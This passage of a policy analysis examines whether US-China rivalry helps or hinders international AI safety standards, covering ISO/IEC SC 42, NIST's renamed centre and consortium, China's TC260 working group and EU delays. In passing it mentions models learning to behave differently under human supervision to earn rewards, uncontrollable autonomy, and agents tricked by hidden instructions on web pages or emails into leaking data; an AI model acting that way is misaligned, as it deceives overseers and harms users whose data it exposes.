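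Political attention to Huawei mostly produced rules outside 3GPP. The EU's 5G toolbox, a set of measures that member states agreed in January 2020, recommends that governments restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network and check that operators implement the security measures in existing 5G standards. Such checks could close the gap in identity encryption. Public debate was largely about the suppliers, and even on that issue governments adopted different policies. Germany reached only a tentative agreement on Huawei in July 2024, which Ifri (2025), a French think tank, considers largely symbolic.

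Restricting a supplier can still improve security. If Huawei's equipment gave Beijing a way into European networks, removing it would close that route, but it wouldn't fix weaknesses in SS7, null encryption or stolen SIM keys, which affect networks regardless of who supplied the equipment.

### Shared weaknesses in AI

Governments could easily repeat this with AI. Banning Chinese models from government offices deals with one source of risk, but it doesn't show whether American models would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers everywhere use similar training methods, so their models probably share many weaknesses. Rivalry gives each government much more reason to publicise the other side's failures than to fund research into failures its own companies share.

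Delegations negotiating a frontier safety standard would be tempted to compromise by making protection optional. A committee might require every developer to have a procedure for testing for dangerous capabilities but let each developer decide when to use it. Delegations could agree to this fairly easily, but it would let a developer comply without ever running a test.

The parallel with forward secrecy is closest where a government benefits from a weak standard, as it might if model weights abroad were poorly protected. No agency has an obvious reason to want weak tests for biological misuse, so cost or delay is more likely to be the main obstacle there. SC 42 requires technical comments with a negative vote, which gives some protection against unexplained objections, though a delegation determined to object can usually come up with a comment.

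3GPP publishes its emails, proposals and meeting reports, so ten Oever and Becker could find out which countries' companies had objected to forward secrecy. ISO and IEC committees share most of their working documents only with members, so outsiders might never learn of a similar objection in SC 42.

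## Whether competition brings people and money to safety standards

AI safety standards offer little of the patent income that helped draw engineers to 3GPP, so the people who write them need another source of support. Fear of losing ground to a rival could motivate that support. The US and Chinese governments both give AI standards more attention than they used to, but rivalry explains less of the resulting work than officials suggest, and only some of that work concerns frontier risks.

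### How fear of a rival could help

According to this argument, when a government sees a rival's delegates winning posts and drafting texts, it worries that its own companies will have to follow foreign rules, so it pays for more experts or presses firms to send them. Some of these experts then work on safety, because SC 42 handles safety drafts along with its other drafts. Extra people matter most when a project is new, because it needs five countries to promise experts, and a country that joined the committee to watch China might be the fifth.

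Suppose a legislature approves $6 million a year to counter Chinese influence, enough for 20 engineers at about $300,000 each, and two of them end up working on frontier safety. Paying for those two directly would have cost $600,000 a year. But the legislature might never have approved even that much for safety alone, while plenty of politicians will vote for money to compete with China. In that case, rivalry would be a wasteful way to fund safety standards, but it would still provide two engineers who otherwise wouldn't have been funded.

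American lawmakers have already accepted the first part of this argument. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended that the United States participate more actively in setting technology standards. The defence authorisation act for 2021 then required three government bodies to consider how to strengthen American representation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set up a pilot programme to help smaller firms and civil society take part, but it still had no funding in February 2023, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise's *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023). In January 2025 the Asia Society was still telling the incoming Trump administration that China's role in standards was an "urgent challenge".

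In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the fullest recent case that the United States should engage in standards work because China does. They cite Chinese government figures showing that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025, many related to AI and the internet. Chinese organisations also tried to lead work on 285 international standards that year, considerably more than in 2024. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that some of this activity may be aimed at volume, but they still think it gives China a possible first-mover advantage, especially if the United States stays away.

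Their main concern is the market for American AI. If other countries copied Chinese rules on training data and political content, an American developer would have to build a separate model for those countries, leave them to Chinese competitors, or censor its answers. Safety is relevant only because the American and Chinese governments share some aims, such as keeping bioterrorists and cybercriminals from using AI. An American expert who went to a meeting to oppose a censorship clause could stay to improve a clause on biological misuse, but the proposal sets aside no people or money for that.

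Wong and Fedasiuk also complain that the Trump administration has treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation instead of a place worth competing for influence. If they are right, years of alarm about China did not produce the engagement that competition was supposed to bring.

### Participation in ISO and IEC

China has certainly sent more people to standards bodies, or at least joined more of their committees. The United States Studies Centre found that China was a participating member of 465 ISO committees in 2005 and 763 in 2024. Sheehan and Feldgoise counted 668 in 2021. If the two counts are comparable, China joined about 13 committees a year up to 2021 and 32 a year after that. China has long been among the most active members of the IEC, and took part in 195 of its 216 committees. It ran 15 IEC secretariats in 2024, up from six in 2012, while Germany ran 38 and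 the United States 27.

The United States participated in slightly fewer ISO committees in 2024 than in 2017, even though its politicians became alarmed about China during that period. Its participation should have risen if fear of China led other countries to participate more. Participation by other major Western countries did grow, but the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom all held fewer ISO leadership posts than they had around 2015.

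These figures cover all of ISO's work, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The United States may have withdrawn from older industries while keeping its best people on new technology, and ANSI holds SC 42's secretariat. The counts also don't show how many people each country sends. China could have one delegate on a committee where Germany has five. Participation can also rise for reasons unrelated to this rivalry. Iran joined 149 more ISO committees between 2017 and 2024, and the Centre could not tell why.

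Official promises are also weak evidence that competition brings people and money to safety standards. For example, the United States and the European Union set up a mechanism for sharing information on strategic standards, but some critics describe it as an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful".

### Why presence is a poor measure of control

Sheehan and Feldgoise wrote before the Centre published its counts, but their argument applies to those counts too. They think Washington overestimates what a country can do with a large delegation. A government that wants a bad standard has to get it past the other experts and then persuade companies to use it. Each participant's vote counts for less in a larger committee, and companies can ignore a voluntary standard that doesn't suit them. CSET's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* makes the same point and treats telecoms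 as an exception.

Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for signs of manipulation. In 2021 NIST asked American organisations about China's role in standards, and the pair read the replies of 15 private-sector bodies, most of them industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. Standards professionals told the pair privately that Chinese participants usually followed the rules. Companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington, so Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative and want a wider survey.

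Other reports raised similar doubts about the numbers. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found that Chinese representation was far from disproportionate to the size of China's economy, and that the United States held at least half the votes in 11 of the 39 organisations studied. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) says American security officials misused data that NIST collected in 2019 when they treated a growing number of Chinese submissions as growing influence.

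Exaggerated fears can still raise money, so this criticism doesn't refute the mobilisation argument. It does suggest that the money may go to the wrong things, because a government that measures influence by the number of proposals has a reason to pay for proposals. China's government subsidises firms for each proposal they submit to an international body, and according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, this has produced many weak proposals that other experts have to read and reject.

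Competition has hurt ITU's telecoms standards arm most. A study cited by the United States Studies Centre found that Chinese companies' share of contributions to ITU standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Some American companies have stopped taking part. Chinese spending therefore brought in more contributions but drove away some of the people qualified to judge them. SC 42's approval rules protect it better against weak proposals, but its members would still have to read them.

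Sheehan and Feldgoise want the US government to pay travel and salary costs for small firms and civil society groups, extend research tax breaks to standards work, and speed up visas for foreign participants. This would probably help frontier safety more than a general effort to match China's numbers, because many specialists in AI risk work at universities and non-profits that cannot afford to keep someone in standards meetings.

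### The American centre for testing AI

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. An executive order later renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal government, as Dinner (2026) reported from NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Because the second name change was government-wide, it is weak evidence of the centre's priorities.

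The 2025 change to the US AI Safety Institute was more controversial. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw it as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

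Both sides of this question can find support in the centre's present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. It also helps write security guidelines and assists industry with voluntary standards. A frontier safety standard would need all of this work. But the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which may leave little room for loss of control, a risk that is harder to demonstrate in advance.

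The rest of the mandate is openly competitive. The centre compares American systems with those of adversaries, examines foreign models for backdoors, and follows the state of international competition. It also defends American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and works with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. An expert the centre sends to SC 42 could therefore have instructions both to strengthen a test for biological misuse and to resist a rule that would slow American companies.

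The centre's publications are similarly mixed. NIST's list includes four entries since June 2025 on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also includes a joint exercise with the British institute, work on the statistics of model evaluations, and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The incident practices have no obvious connection with China, and frontier developers could use them directly.

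The tests of Chinese models are the best American evidence for the mobilisation argument. A government that worries about DeepSeek pays people to examine it, and they can use the same tests on American models. Competition also appears to have helped with recruitment. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to help deliver America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, through federal jobs, guest research posts and other arrangements. Wong and Fedasiuk note, however, that export controls have dominated the plan's international pillar so far. These controls restrict what China can buy but don't provide staff for standards committees.

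### NIST's consortium before and after

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that work with it on measuring AI. The consortium had more than 280 members under its original name. NIST renamed it and revised its aims on 29 May 2026. The table compares the founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), with NIST's new notice (2026) and the press release issued the same day.

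| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| Purpose of the measurements | To promote "safe and trustworthy" AI, particularly the most advanced systems | To promote the development and use of AI |
| Authority | Executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | AI law of 2020, executive order of January 2025 on American leadership, AI Action Plan |
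| Standards | Guidelines to help industry standards develop | Zero draft on testing, for private standards bodies to take up |
| Dangerous abilities | Guidance and benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm | Group on chemical and biological security; toolkit for assessing risks and impacts |
| Attacks on models | Guidance on red teaming and on secure development of generative AI | Part of a project with the US intelligence services' research agency |
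| Digital content | Tools for authenticating it | No group of its own |
| Promoting American products | Not among the nine tasks | One of the consortium's stated aims |

NIST also changed the list of expertise it wants from members. The 2023 notice named 17 areas. Ten are still on the current list, including governance, testing and interpretability. NIST removed the other seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods and fairness. It added one area, security vulnerabilities.

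The consortium's work may have changed less than the language used to describe it. A red-teaming specialist could still join as an expert in testing. The consortium was never only about safety, since the 2023 notice also mentioned encouraging "even more extraordinary AI technological innovations", a phrase that NIST's deputy director repeated almost exactly in 2026. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST says it expects much of the earlier work to continue and encourages foreign organisations to apply, subject to screening. But it also limits what members can say about the consortium to a set text, which describes the aim as "innovative and secure" AI, where the founding notice had "safe and trustworthy".

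The group most relevant to frontier safety covers chemical and biological security. NIST says it is "restarting" this group, so the group restores earlier work rather than adding to it. In July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August 2026, so some members had presumably been waiting for months.

The early membership of NIST's AI safety consortium suggests that work on safety standards can attract organisations without appeals to rivalry. More than 280 joined when the stated aim was safety, and the founding notice doesn't mention China or American leadership. NIST is now seeking new members under an agenda that includes promoting American technology, which may attract more companies.

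### The initiative on AI agents

In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative to support industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code or managing email. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises both wider adoption and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

Under the initiative, NIST is to help industry write standards and maintain American leadership in international bodies, support open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and fund research into agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols, and that NIST develops security evaluations that customers can use to compare products.

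Part of this work could make frontier AI safer. If every agent had a reliable digital identity, an investigator could more easily find out whose agent had broken into a company's network. Security tests could show whether an attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in an email. But most of the initiative is about compatibility and customers' confidence, and none of it would set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. NIST says it worries that the market will be fragmented and adoption will slow if agents don't work well with other systems. It also planned to hold meetings, starting in April, on what was stopping particular industries from using AI.

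### China's new working group

China's TC260 set up a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026. Previously, a group on emerging technologies did most of this work while also covering other subjects, such as quantum computing. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, takes the change as a sign that AI safety is becoming a higher priority.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group, known as WG9. Its vice-chairs come from institutions concerned mostly with security: the national cybersecurity emergency team, a think tank under the industry ministry, a research institute of the police ministry, and a national centre for evaluating the security of information technology. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results.

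WG9 met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). That is a large meeting for one country's working group, with nearly half as many people as there are experts in all of SC 42. But many attendees may also have worked with the older group, so the turnout doesn't show how many people are new to safety standards.

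TC260's plan for 2026 gives a better idea of what they will do. It lists six priorities:

- classifying AI applications by their security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- securing services that imitate human companions
- agent safety
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and personal information

These priorities mostly concern products already in use. A standard on agents or guardrails could cover frontier models, but the list doesn't mention biological weapons or capability thresholds. WG9 also has to propose a plan for a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 published the first version of such a plan in January 2025 and has since updated its AI safety framework, so a revised plan may cover frontier risks more explicitly.

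The committee has gone furthest on agents. It published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of control. The same issue announced that Concordia AI, the newsletter's publisher, had joined WG9. This adds a specialist safety organisation to the group, but it also gives the publisher a stake in what it reports.

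### Other reasons for the effort

China's role in standards was growing well before Washington treated it as a threat, so rivalry cannot have started that growth, though it may have sped it up. Chinese committee memberships were already rising in the 2000s, and the government began reforming its standards system in 2014 as part of its industrial policy.

New products explain much of the recent work on agents. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through China, and on 5 February a government vulnerability database carried a warning that some versions were insecure. In mid-March the cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely. China was already drafting a national standard on agent security, and Concordia AI expects the episode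 to speed up that work. The American initiative dates from the same weeks, but the timing is weak evidence of a race because both governments were dealing with the same kind of software.

New AI abilities may also be changing American policy. Wong and Fedasiuk think Washington's preference for light regulation could be weakening now that Anthropic has announced that its Mythos model could exploit unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. The model is American and would have caused alarm even without competition from China.

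Some standards follow from domestic law. The Chinese government issued draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and final ones on 10 April 2026. TC260 put the security of these services on its list six days before the final version, almost certainly because companies would need detailed guidance on complying. In the United States, the consortium began under one president's order on safe AI and changed its aims under another president's order on American leadership. China's participation in ISO was rising throughout, so the change of government better explains the new wording than anything China did.

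Companies have their own reasons to take part, since they want agents that work with one another's software and tests that reassure customers. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February, before WG9 existed. In the United States, developers appear to have contributed a good deal to INCITS 594202x, the project on frontier risks.

The tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai models are harder to explain without rivalry. Any government might test a powerful model that anyone can download, but competition is the reason to look for foreign backdoors and compare the results with American models. The tests help safety standards if NIST publishes the method in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat it. A finding that the Chinese model is less capable or less secure than an American one may be just as useful for competing with China without those details.

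## Whether competition pushes safety off the standards agenda

Competition could bring more experts into standards bodies but leave fewer of them working on safety, if governments steer them towards standards that are quick to finish or that benefit domestic industries. China's latest tally of its international AI standards seems to fit this pattern, because most of the standards it lists are for particular sectors. In SC 42, however, the number of safety projects has not fallen, and one of the projects most relevant to frontier AI began as a Chinese proposal.

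### How crowding out would work

Suppose a country has ten AI standards experts who can each spare 20 days a year, for a total of 200 days. If its government asks them to lead three standards for factories and hospitals, and each standard takes 40 days a year, they have 80 days left for everything else, including safety. But this reduces safety work only if the same people would otherwise have done it. An engineer who specialises in water networks, for example, would probably not have designed a test for biological misuse.

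One country's projects also take up other countries' time. SC 42 normally sends each standard to its members at least three times, so ten more standards would give every participating member about 30 more documents to assess. This would be a much greater burden for a delegation of two than for a delegation of 20.

Governments make the problem worse when they count standards as national achievements, because an easy standard adds as much to the total as a hard one. In China, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan by the industry ministry and three other agencies, guides domestic and international work on AI standards. *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (呼, 杨 and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mainly by people at Chinese companies and research institutes, reports that the plan called for China to help write at least 20 international standards by 2026.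 The survey also found that standards for technical performance advance faster than those for safety governance, partly because the major economies regulate AI differently and need longer to agree. Officials trying to meet a numerical target therefore have a reason to avoid frontier safety standards.

Standards that suit a country's own products are attractive too. Zhu describes how the Chinese state gave Alibaba access to data on city infrastructure and Tencent access to public medical data. Companies with this head start benefit if an international standard for smart cities or medical AI resembles what they already sell. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities offers them no comparable advantage and could delay their models. American officials face a similar temptation because NIST's AI work now includes promoting American products.

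### China's 78 standards

On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, a deputy department head at China's market regulator, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of them are foundational, covering areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49, or 63%, are for particular sectors, including smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management. Xinhua describes the sectoral work as drawing on China's "mature industrial practices", as one would expect if China chose topics to suit its own industries.

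It is impossible to tell whether China's 63% is high, though, because there is no matching figure for the United States, Germany or Japan. AI has so many uses that most countries may well lead more standards for its applications than for its foundations.

The labels are also a poor guide to what the standards contain. One of the sectoral examples in 央视新闻's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a state television report, is a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to anticipate faults in industrial equipment. This series could help prevent accidents, whereas a foundational standard for data might have nothing to do with safety. The total also includes both finished and unfinished work. The first part of the maintenance series has been published, but a standard for running smart cities is only an approved project.

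According to the same report, China has nearly 400 people registered for AI work in ISO and IEC but only 155 registrations in SC 42, and one person may hold several of those. So at least about 240 must work in other committees, many of them presumably on sectoral standards. If they come mostly from manufacturing and city management, the 49 sectoral projects took few people away from frontier safety. The 29 foundational projects are more likely to compete with safety for the same experts, but the regulator has not said how many of those projects are about safety.

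### What SC 42 works on

Any crowding out of safety work would be easier to see in SC 42's own programme. In June 2026 ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 in development, not counting one it had withdrawn. The table sorts them by title.

| Group | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk | 12 | 13 |
| Data | 13 | 5 |
| Applications | 2 | 5 |
| Terminology | 2 | 5 |
| Everything else | 14 | 21 |
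| Total | 43 | 49 |

A title counts as safety and risk if it mentions any of these:

- risk, safety, bias, impact, incidents, red teaming, or ethical and societal concerns
- trustworthiness, or a quality that contributes to it, such as robustness, resilience, reliability, controllability, transparency, explainability or human oversight

The data group includes big data and training text collections. The applications group covers use cases and particular industries, and the terminology group includes SC 42's general framework for machine learning. A title that fits more than one group goes in the one nearest the top of the table. "Everything else" mostly covers quality, testing, computing methods and management.

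Safety makes up 28% of the published titles and 27% of those in development, so its share has barely fallen. Data's share has fallen the most, from 30% to 10%. The share for applications has doubled but is still only a tenth of the work in progress. This low figure is not evidence that China's 63% is unusual, because SC 42 leaves most sectoral standards to other committees, including those that China's 15 sectoral standards bodies work with.

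The trend is less steady when projects are grouped by start date. ISO/IEC JTC 1's summaries of SC 42 meetings list 13 new projects or ballots from October 2019 to October 2020, counting each project once, and three of them were about safety. From April 2021 to April 2023 there were 18, eight of them about safety. Another 40 titles were in development in June 2026 but do not appear in those summaries, so most of them probably started later. Nine of the 40 are about safety. The safety share therefore rose from 23% to 44% and then fell back to about 23%, while the number of safety projects never fell. The recent drop could be a mild form of crowding out, but it could also mean SC 42 took on more work of every kind. The last group leaves out anything SC 42 both started and finished after April 2023.

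Sorting by title puts ISO/IEC 42001 in "everything else" because its title mentions only a management system. Moving it to the safety group, along with the documents on auditing and implementing it, would make safety 33% of published titles and 29% of those in development. Three of the 13 safety titles in development are parts of one project on functional safety, and counting them as one would lower safety's share of titles in development to 23%. Sorting by title also doesn't account for how many people work on a project or how demanding its text is.

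The biggest weakness is that most of these safety titles have little to do with frontier AI. A standard on bias in systems that classify loan applicants counts as much as one on red teaming. Three projects that seem especially relevant to frontier models cover generative AI risks, red teaming, and the data an incident report should contain. All three are still in development, and none of the 92 titles mentions frontier AI or dangerous capabilities.

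### Surveillance standards at the ITU

The clearest example of companies proposing standards for their own products comes from outside SC 42. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so the companies stood to gain in markets where they already sold equipment. Human rights advocates complained that hardly any privacy experts attended the meetings.

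These proposals fit the crowding-out argument in one respect, because the companies were using ITU's time to promote their own products. But they didn't displace any frontier safety work, since ITU wasn't doing any. The harm was that people who might have insisted on privacy protections were missing from the discussion. And a company that sells cameras would have a reason to write camera standards even if China and the United States were on good terms.

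ITU has remained a productive venue for AI standards. 呼 and colleagues count more than 120 ITU standards related to AI by April 2025, compared with 37 from SC 42 a few months later. Some of the ITU standards deal with deepfakes and the protection of personal data, so even ITU's agenda is not purely commercial.

### China's guideline on generative AI

In November's announcement, the regulator also described a guideline on risks in generative AI as the world's first international standards proposal for governing the technology. The guideline's title matches that of an SC 42 project, ISO/IEC TS 25568. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a standards proposal. The South China Morning Post's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* reports that the companies worked together on security testing standards for generative AI in 2024. A non-profit, the World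 Digital Technology Academy, released those standards in Geneva, outside ISO and IEC.

The guideline began with an April 2024 form, SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The form proposed that An Qing of Alibaba lead the project in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convenor. It identified three gaps in the existing standards: ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't list the sources of risk specific to generative AI, ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for them, and no ISO standard specifies who should deal with which risk.

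The project soon became less Chinese, at least on paper. The ISO/IEC ballot form (2024) for that October's vote listed SC 42 as the proposer and the committee's American manager as the contact, though An was still the proposed leader. Work began on 12 February 2025, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Information technology*. The consultation on the committee draft opened on 8 May 2026 (ISO/IEC project record), almost nine months later than planned.

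The regulator said China had written the guideline with several other countries but didn't name them. Foreign partners are normal in SC 42, because every project needs experts from several countries. The text is far from final. A *Global Times* commentary, *生成式AI风险治理有了“中国方案”* (2026), welcomes it as a "China plan" but acknowledges that it still has to go through the international procedure. SC 42 intends to publish it as a Technical Specification. Because it is guidance, companies could not be certified for following it.

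ISO's outline draft from June 2024 covers several frontier AI risks. One of its eight objectives is to prevent catastrophic threats, for example from a model that makes it easier to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The outline also mentions models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Under another objective, it warns of "uncontrollable model autonomy" and of models that learn to behave differently under human supervision to earn higher rewards. But it also calls for generated content to align with "mainstream social values", which could give a government a way to introduce political controls.

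The outline also divides responsibility more carefully than ISO/IEC 23894. For instance, a company that trains a model can do little on its own about malicious users, so the outline assigns part of the responsibility for dealing with them to the companies that run the platform or sell the service. This could help with frontier models, where one company often builds the model and others put it into products.

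However, the outline doesn't define how much risk is too much. Its headings for consequences, likelihood, treatment and controls had no text under them. SC 42 may have filled these in since, but only people with access to the committee's documents can read the 2026 draft, so outsiders don't know whether it still includes the passages on weapons and loss of control. When officials described the guideline in November, they gave deepfakes and model "poisoning" (corrupting a model through its data) as examples. Most governments already worry about both, and neither requires a limit on what a model can do.

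Rivalry plausibly helped to produce this project. A country that wants credit for leading has a reason to look for important subjects that nobody else has claimed, and in April 2024 generative AI risk was one of them. SAC made its proposal more than two years before ANSI called for people to join the American project on frontier risks. Chinese officials later publicised the guideline alongside their tally of 78 standards. Counting standards as achievements may therefore have added a safety project to SC 42's programme rather than crowding one out.

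But China had other reasons to propose it. As Zhu notes, TC260 had already written domestic security requirements for generative AI services. It published them about a month before the proposal, so SAC may have wanted to build on them. Alibaba sells generative AI and would benefit from clearer rules on which company is responsible for what. Chatbots had also spread so quickly that some country would probably have proposed a similar standard soon. Rivalry may have influenced who led the project more than whether it happened.

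### The neglect of frontier safety before the rivalry sharpened

A stronger objection to the crowding-out argument is that there was very little frontier safety work to displace. In April 2019, a month before the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the research group GovAI published Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*. The paper found that international efforts had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns. In a passage quoted in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Cihon warned that such standards might not be enough to achieve other aims, such as "a culture of responsible deployment".

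The way ISO and IEC choose their work helps explain the gap. They respond to market need rather than setting their own agenda, and their members demonstrate that need by proposing and approving projects. Companies gain little from protecting people who will never be their customers, so frontier safety could lack a sponsor even if governments weren't competing to lead.

Cihon's finding is limited evidence, though. Rivalry over technology was already under way in 2018, when the United States cut ZTE off from American parts. AI models at the time also could not have given much help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, so it is not surprising that nobody was writing standards for those risks. The finding does show that the gap existed before standards bodies had much AI work to fight over, but not whether rivalry has kept it open since.

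SC 42's programme suggests that the technology has had more influence on the agenda. Its projects on generative AI risks, red teaming and incident data do not appear in the meeting summaries up to April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Scientific progress matters too. In a 2024 plan, NIST treated shared testing methods and incident response as urgent and ready for standards, but judged that techniques for interpreting models needed more research first. SC 42 now has projects on red teaming and incident data.

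If China stopped leading sectoral standards, SC 42 would probably still not adopt a capability threshold. Some country would still have to propose one, and the scientific disagreements over testing would remain.

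## Whether competition slows agreement

Even after SC 42 approves a safety project, the standard can take years to finish. Rivalry could delay it further if delegates distrust one another's drafts, but there is little public evidence that this has happened in SC 42. The EU's standards for its AI Act are very late even though China has no vote on them, and specialists in AI standards blame slow progress mainly on causes other than rivalry.

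### How distrust could lengthen drafting

Delegates who distrust a rival search its draft for hidden advantages and submit more comments, each of which the committee has to answer. If two rival delegations each submit 100 extra comments and the experts settle 25 at each fortnightly meeting, the extra comments take up eight meetings, or 16 weeks. The delay grows if delegates have to check new wording with officials at home.

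Delay is a likelier tactic than a blocking vote, because a country can submit comments alone but needs allies to defeat a ballot.

Rivalry could also lead governments to reopen text that the experts thought they had settled. A government might ignore a draft for a year, notice that its rival is promoting it, and then send new experts who question the definitions. They may have good reasons, but the group still has to repeat the discussion.

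Rivals can still agree quickly if they want to. At 3GPP, companies settled the contested choice of codes for 5G in three meetings between August and November 2016. But they wanted to start selling equipment, and SC 42 would face no comparable commercial pressure to finish a standard on dangerous capabilities.

### What standards specialists blame

Outsiders can see very little of how standards are developed, so Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who work with them, including experts from the traditional standards bodies, people at competing institutions such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and industry. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them. Their case study was fairness in large language models, a relatively mature subject that the newest models had made more complicated.

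The interviewees described four obstacles: weak incentives to adopt standards, disagreement over values, uneven participation, and the speed and complexity of the technology. Weak adoption gives companies less reason to help draft standards, though it doesn't directly lengthen drafting. Interviewees also doubted that certifying a language model is worthwhile, because its developer may change it soon after the audit.

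Disagreement over values makes it harder for a committee to reach consensus. One interviewee gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, a rough test for discrimination in hiring. If a company hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, the rule treats hiring fewer than 40 of every 100 women who apply as a possible sign of discrimination. The interviewee said that using a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. The two countries are close allies, so such a conflict can delay a standard even without rivalry. Committees sometimes avoid the problem by making the subject more technical. For example, one ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

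Participation was uneven mainly because it takes so much time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted experts whom big technology companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Delegations from poorer countries often abstained. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were also largely absent. OpenAI had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn the procedures. It has since begun planning an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google, so it may now be more interested in standards, though not necessarily in SC 42.

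The fourth obstacle is partly timing, since developers can release several models while a committee drafts one standard. Language models are also harder to standardize than older AI. Researchers know several ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applications into two piles, such as rebalancing its training data. But a language model produces text for many purposes, and experts don't agree on what fairness means across all of them.

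The interviewees did describe text being reopened, but they attributed it to newcomers rather than distrust. Standards bodies had tried to involve more people, many of whom couldn't attend regularly. New members kept joining discussions and reopening points the group had nearly agreed on, and some didn't fully understand the procedures. Rivalry could make this worse even without hostility in the meetings. For example, if fear of China led a government to send 20 new engineers, they would also need time to learn how the process works.

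Rivalry between states is not among the four obstacles, which is weak evidence against the claim that it is a major cause of delay. The questions were about existing standards, how well they suited advanced AI, and which institutions could fill the gaps, so an interviewee might have seen no reason to bring up China. Disagreement over values could also include disagreement between China and the West.

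A study of fairness also cannot settle whether competition slows agreement on standards for catastrophic risks. Rivals have more reason to be wary of each other's proposals for testing whether AI helps with biological weapons, because such a test might reveal a military secret, while a test for bias is unlikely to. But governments probably find it easier to agree that an engineered pandemic would be terrible than to agree on what is fair. Roberts and Ziosi present the case as an illustration and don't claim that it represents all of AI governance.

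### Europe's delays without a Chinese vote

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. Its voting members are European national standards bodies, so China has no vote. If Chinese votes were the main cause of slow agreement on AI standards, this committee should have been much quicker than it has been.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission asks for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025 |
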